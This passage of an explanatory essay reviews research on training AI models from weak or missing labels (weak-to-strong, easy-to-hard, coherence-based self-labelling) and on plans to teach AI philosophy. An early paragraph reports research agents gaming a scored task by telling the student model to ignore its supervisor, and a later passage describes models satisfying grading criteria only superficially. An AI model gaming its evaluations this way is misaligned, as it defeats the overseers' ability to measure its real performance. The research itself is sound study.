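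The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance on programming worse. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production data, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in the technical report *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the base model's own preferences on that data were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped.

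The agents could submit predictions without limit, and a server scored each submission against the true labels. They also looked for shortcuts. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. For a question with no known answer, there would be no score to guide the search, and a shortcut would be much harder to notice.

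### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer can avoid flawed labels on hard questions by training only on questions easy enough to label correctly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared three versions of a model on hard questions: one trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no extra training. Training on easy questions usually produced 70–100% of the improvement that training on hard ones did. For example, models trained on high-school science questions improved on college-level ones, and models trained on arithmetic problems with two or three steps improved on problems with six or more.

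Easy questions can even be better to train on, because they cost less to label and the labels contain fewer errors. Like Burns and colleagues, Hase and colleagues suspect that training mostly brings out knowledge the model already has. They also saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the test questions are much harder than the training questions.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They measured difficulty from the results of thousands of models, using a formula from educational testing:

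P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model's ability and a question's difficulty are measured on the same scale. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance on one that is two units easier. Researchers sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, it sometimes left a model worse than it had been without any training.

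The two studies may disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade, but Kordi and colleagues found that human measures poorly predict what is hard for models. For example, the number of steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. If "easy" and "hard" questions are about equally hard for a model, transfer between them is unsurprising. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also got good transfer with a measure based on models.

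Other results are also mixed. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), models that wrote solutions got worse when they moved from easy problems to hard ones or from hard to easy. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) divided problems into five difficulty levels and found that reinforcement learning on the hardest two also improved performance on easier problems. Training on easy problems did not carry over to hard ones, which would be the more useful direction for people who can grade only easy problems.

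An unsettled question may not lie on this scale. A college physics problem takes more knowledge and more steps than a school problem, but the standard for a correct answer is the same. In population ethics, people disagree about the standard, so we can't infer what a model will do there from its success at college physics.

### Labels that a model makes for itself

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no outside labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. It gives each set the score

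α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

where α is a constant. To compute mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn, has the model predict it from all the others, and adds up the log probabilities. Calling every claim true would make the labels very easy to predict, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same sum correct.

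The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label that is most likely under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck early. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models on new questions. The last column gives results for contrast-consistent search, an older label-free method that looks inside the model for a signal giving opposite values to a claim and its negation.

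| Task | Trained on supplied labels | Trained on coherent labels | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The second row is encouraging because many people get those questions wrong. The supplied labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks, but for the third they came from individual human annotators. A majority vote of four people decided which test answers counted as correct in the third task, so the 68% measures how well the model predicted the majority's answer.

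*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. The more coherent a set of labels is to a model, the more briefly the model can describe it, and preferring brief descriptions protects against overfitting a small sample. A pre-trained model provides the best available measure of brevity because it has learned from so much data. The theory also suggests a limit, because a model trained on the medical writing of 1975 would probably rate the mistaken explanation of ulcers as the most coherent.

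### When the most obvious pattern is not the truth

Wen and colleagues looked for a task their method could not do by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked a model to judge which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. The model did no better than chance because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method can only bring out a concept that is already salient to the model.

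A feature other than truth may also be more prominent. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested label-free and easy-to-hard methods on Llama 3.1 models. When they added a character who agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Nearly every method sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when prompted to identify the factually correct ones.

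Another test measured how often each method ranked a malicious computer command above a safe one. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, most methods did so no more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A method trained on simple, unrelated true-or-false statements reached 87% with the larger model but 67% with the smaller one.

The test most relevant to unsettled questions mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematical solutions, which are each right or wrong, and middling scores to the value judgements. Some methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, but every method was nearly as confident about the value judgements as about the mathematics. The researchers' measure of relative confidence is 50% when a method is equally confident about both, and every method scored below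 60%.

Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so Wen's full procedure might do better, though they did test a related method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. They also point out that mixing school mathematics with politics is unrealistic. Their main warning is that developers most need these methods where they have no correct labels, and there they can't see when a method has found the wrong pattern. Even in the experiments, some methods found a dividing line without showing which side was true, and the researchers used the known answers to decide.

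### Written criteria as a training signal

A philosophical essay has no answer key, but a developer can list what a good one should do, such as answer the strongest objection, and reward a model for doing it. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, works partly this way. A model compares answers against written principles, and the results help train the assistant. Burns and colleagues note that the method still begins with training on human ratings.

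Wen and colleagues tried a simple version without human ratings. Their only criterion was whether one answer was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than another. They used coherence to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained on the company's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming.

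A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants, so some of the advantage on chat could come from preferences that related models share. Wen and colleagues propose repeating the procedure with more detailed principles, but say people would still have to check that the model interprets those principles as intended.

That check is difficult for philosophy. More detailed criteria can make graders more consistent, as happened with some of the medical and business benchmarks, but a model can meet a criterion superficially. It might learn to add a paragraph that looks like a reply to the strongest objection without answering it. A model trained on grades like the one Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique about Aunt Dahlia would learn to write more critiques like it.

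### Two plans for teaching AI philosophy

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organization Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog discusses how to go beyond such methods. The blogger estimates a 60% or so chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. People gained some philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them for reproduction rather than philosophy, the blogger argues, so a system designed to think clearly might gain more.

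In one of its plans, philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach, and developers train the systems to reason better. Once a system reasons better than the philosophers, it grades the next generation, which grades the one after that. The plan relies on graders being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Few philosophers could have written Derek Parfit's books on ethics, for example, but many can see how good they are.

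Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this must lead to the truth. A perfect follower of Kant might reason as well as a perfect utilitarian, in which case grading their reasoning would never show which one is right. Beyond some level, it might also become impossible to recognize better work. The essay suggests training several separate lines of AI systems and trusting the conclusions they share. But if the systems all learned from the same text, they could also share its mistakes.

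Small errors could also build up. If each generation has a 90% chance of steering the next in the right direction, the chance that ten steps in a row go right is about 35%, although a later generation might correct an earlier mistake.

The essay attributes the other plan to the researcher Carl Shulman and describes it as perhaps the most promising. Developers would build many superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, some of which might give more weight to intuitions and others to simple theories. They would test all the systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the unsettled questions to the ones that did best.

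The essay acknowledges that ethics may require good starting intuitions, which success in physics doesn't guarantee. For example, two systems might forecast equally well, though one relies on intuitions about particular cases and the other on general principles. If they disagreed about population ethics, their forecasting records would give no reason to prefer either view.

### What experiments can say about the plans

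In the experiment closest to the ladder, Burns and colleagues went from a small model to a large one through two intermediate sizes. This improved results clearly on chess, slightly on the language questions and not at all on predicting which answers people prefer. Philosophy seems more like the preference task than like chess, where each puzzle has a best move. Models can also judge some answers better than they can produce them, but on very hard questions even the strictest validators approved more wrong answers than right ones.

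Anthropic's work with agents offers a small test of Shulman's idea. The agents selected training methods by their results on one task, and the researchers then applied those methods to other tasks. The second-best method on chat preferences made the model worse at programming, so good results did not carry over reliably even between two checkable tasks. Shulman's plan would use many more tasks, which should remove methods that exploit the quirks of a single task.

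In all these experiments, the researchers scored the student on questions whose answers they knew, or at least had human labels for, because they could not otherwise have measured what it recovered. The results are evidence that a student can sometimes avoid its supervisor's mistakes when it has already learned the truth, or people's usual judgement, in pre-training. They don't show that it can do so when nobody has found the truth, and they can't show this for questions that may have no true answer.

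Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory and AI for many years, objects that people often can't recognize good philosophy when they see it. His example is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Many professional philosophers would take both boxes, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Dai thinks they are wrong, since people who take only the closed box nearly always end up richer.

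Those philosophers would reply that Dai is wrong. But if the problem has a right answer, then whichever answer is right, many trained people have failed to recognize it after decades of argument. The ladder's first step depends on graders like these. The essay's rule of grading the reasoning and not the conclusion helps only if the graders can recognize a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

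Dai also worries that a model might learn good philosophy in pre-training and then lose it, because training on human ratings rewards arguments that look good to the raters. Even if the model kept the ability, users might not know which philosophers to ask it to imitate. One possible reply is that a capable model, asked to do what is truly good, would detect weaknesses in its philosophy and work to fix them. But it would need to tell an improvement from a merely persuasive argument, and nobody has a set of correct answers to train it on.
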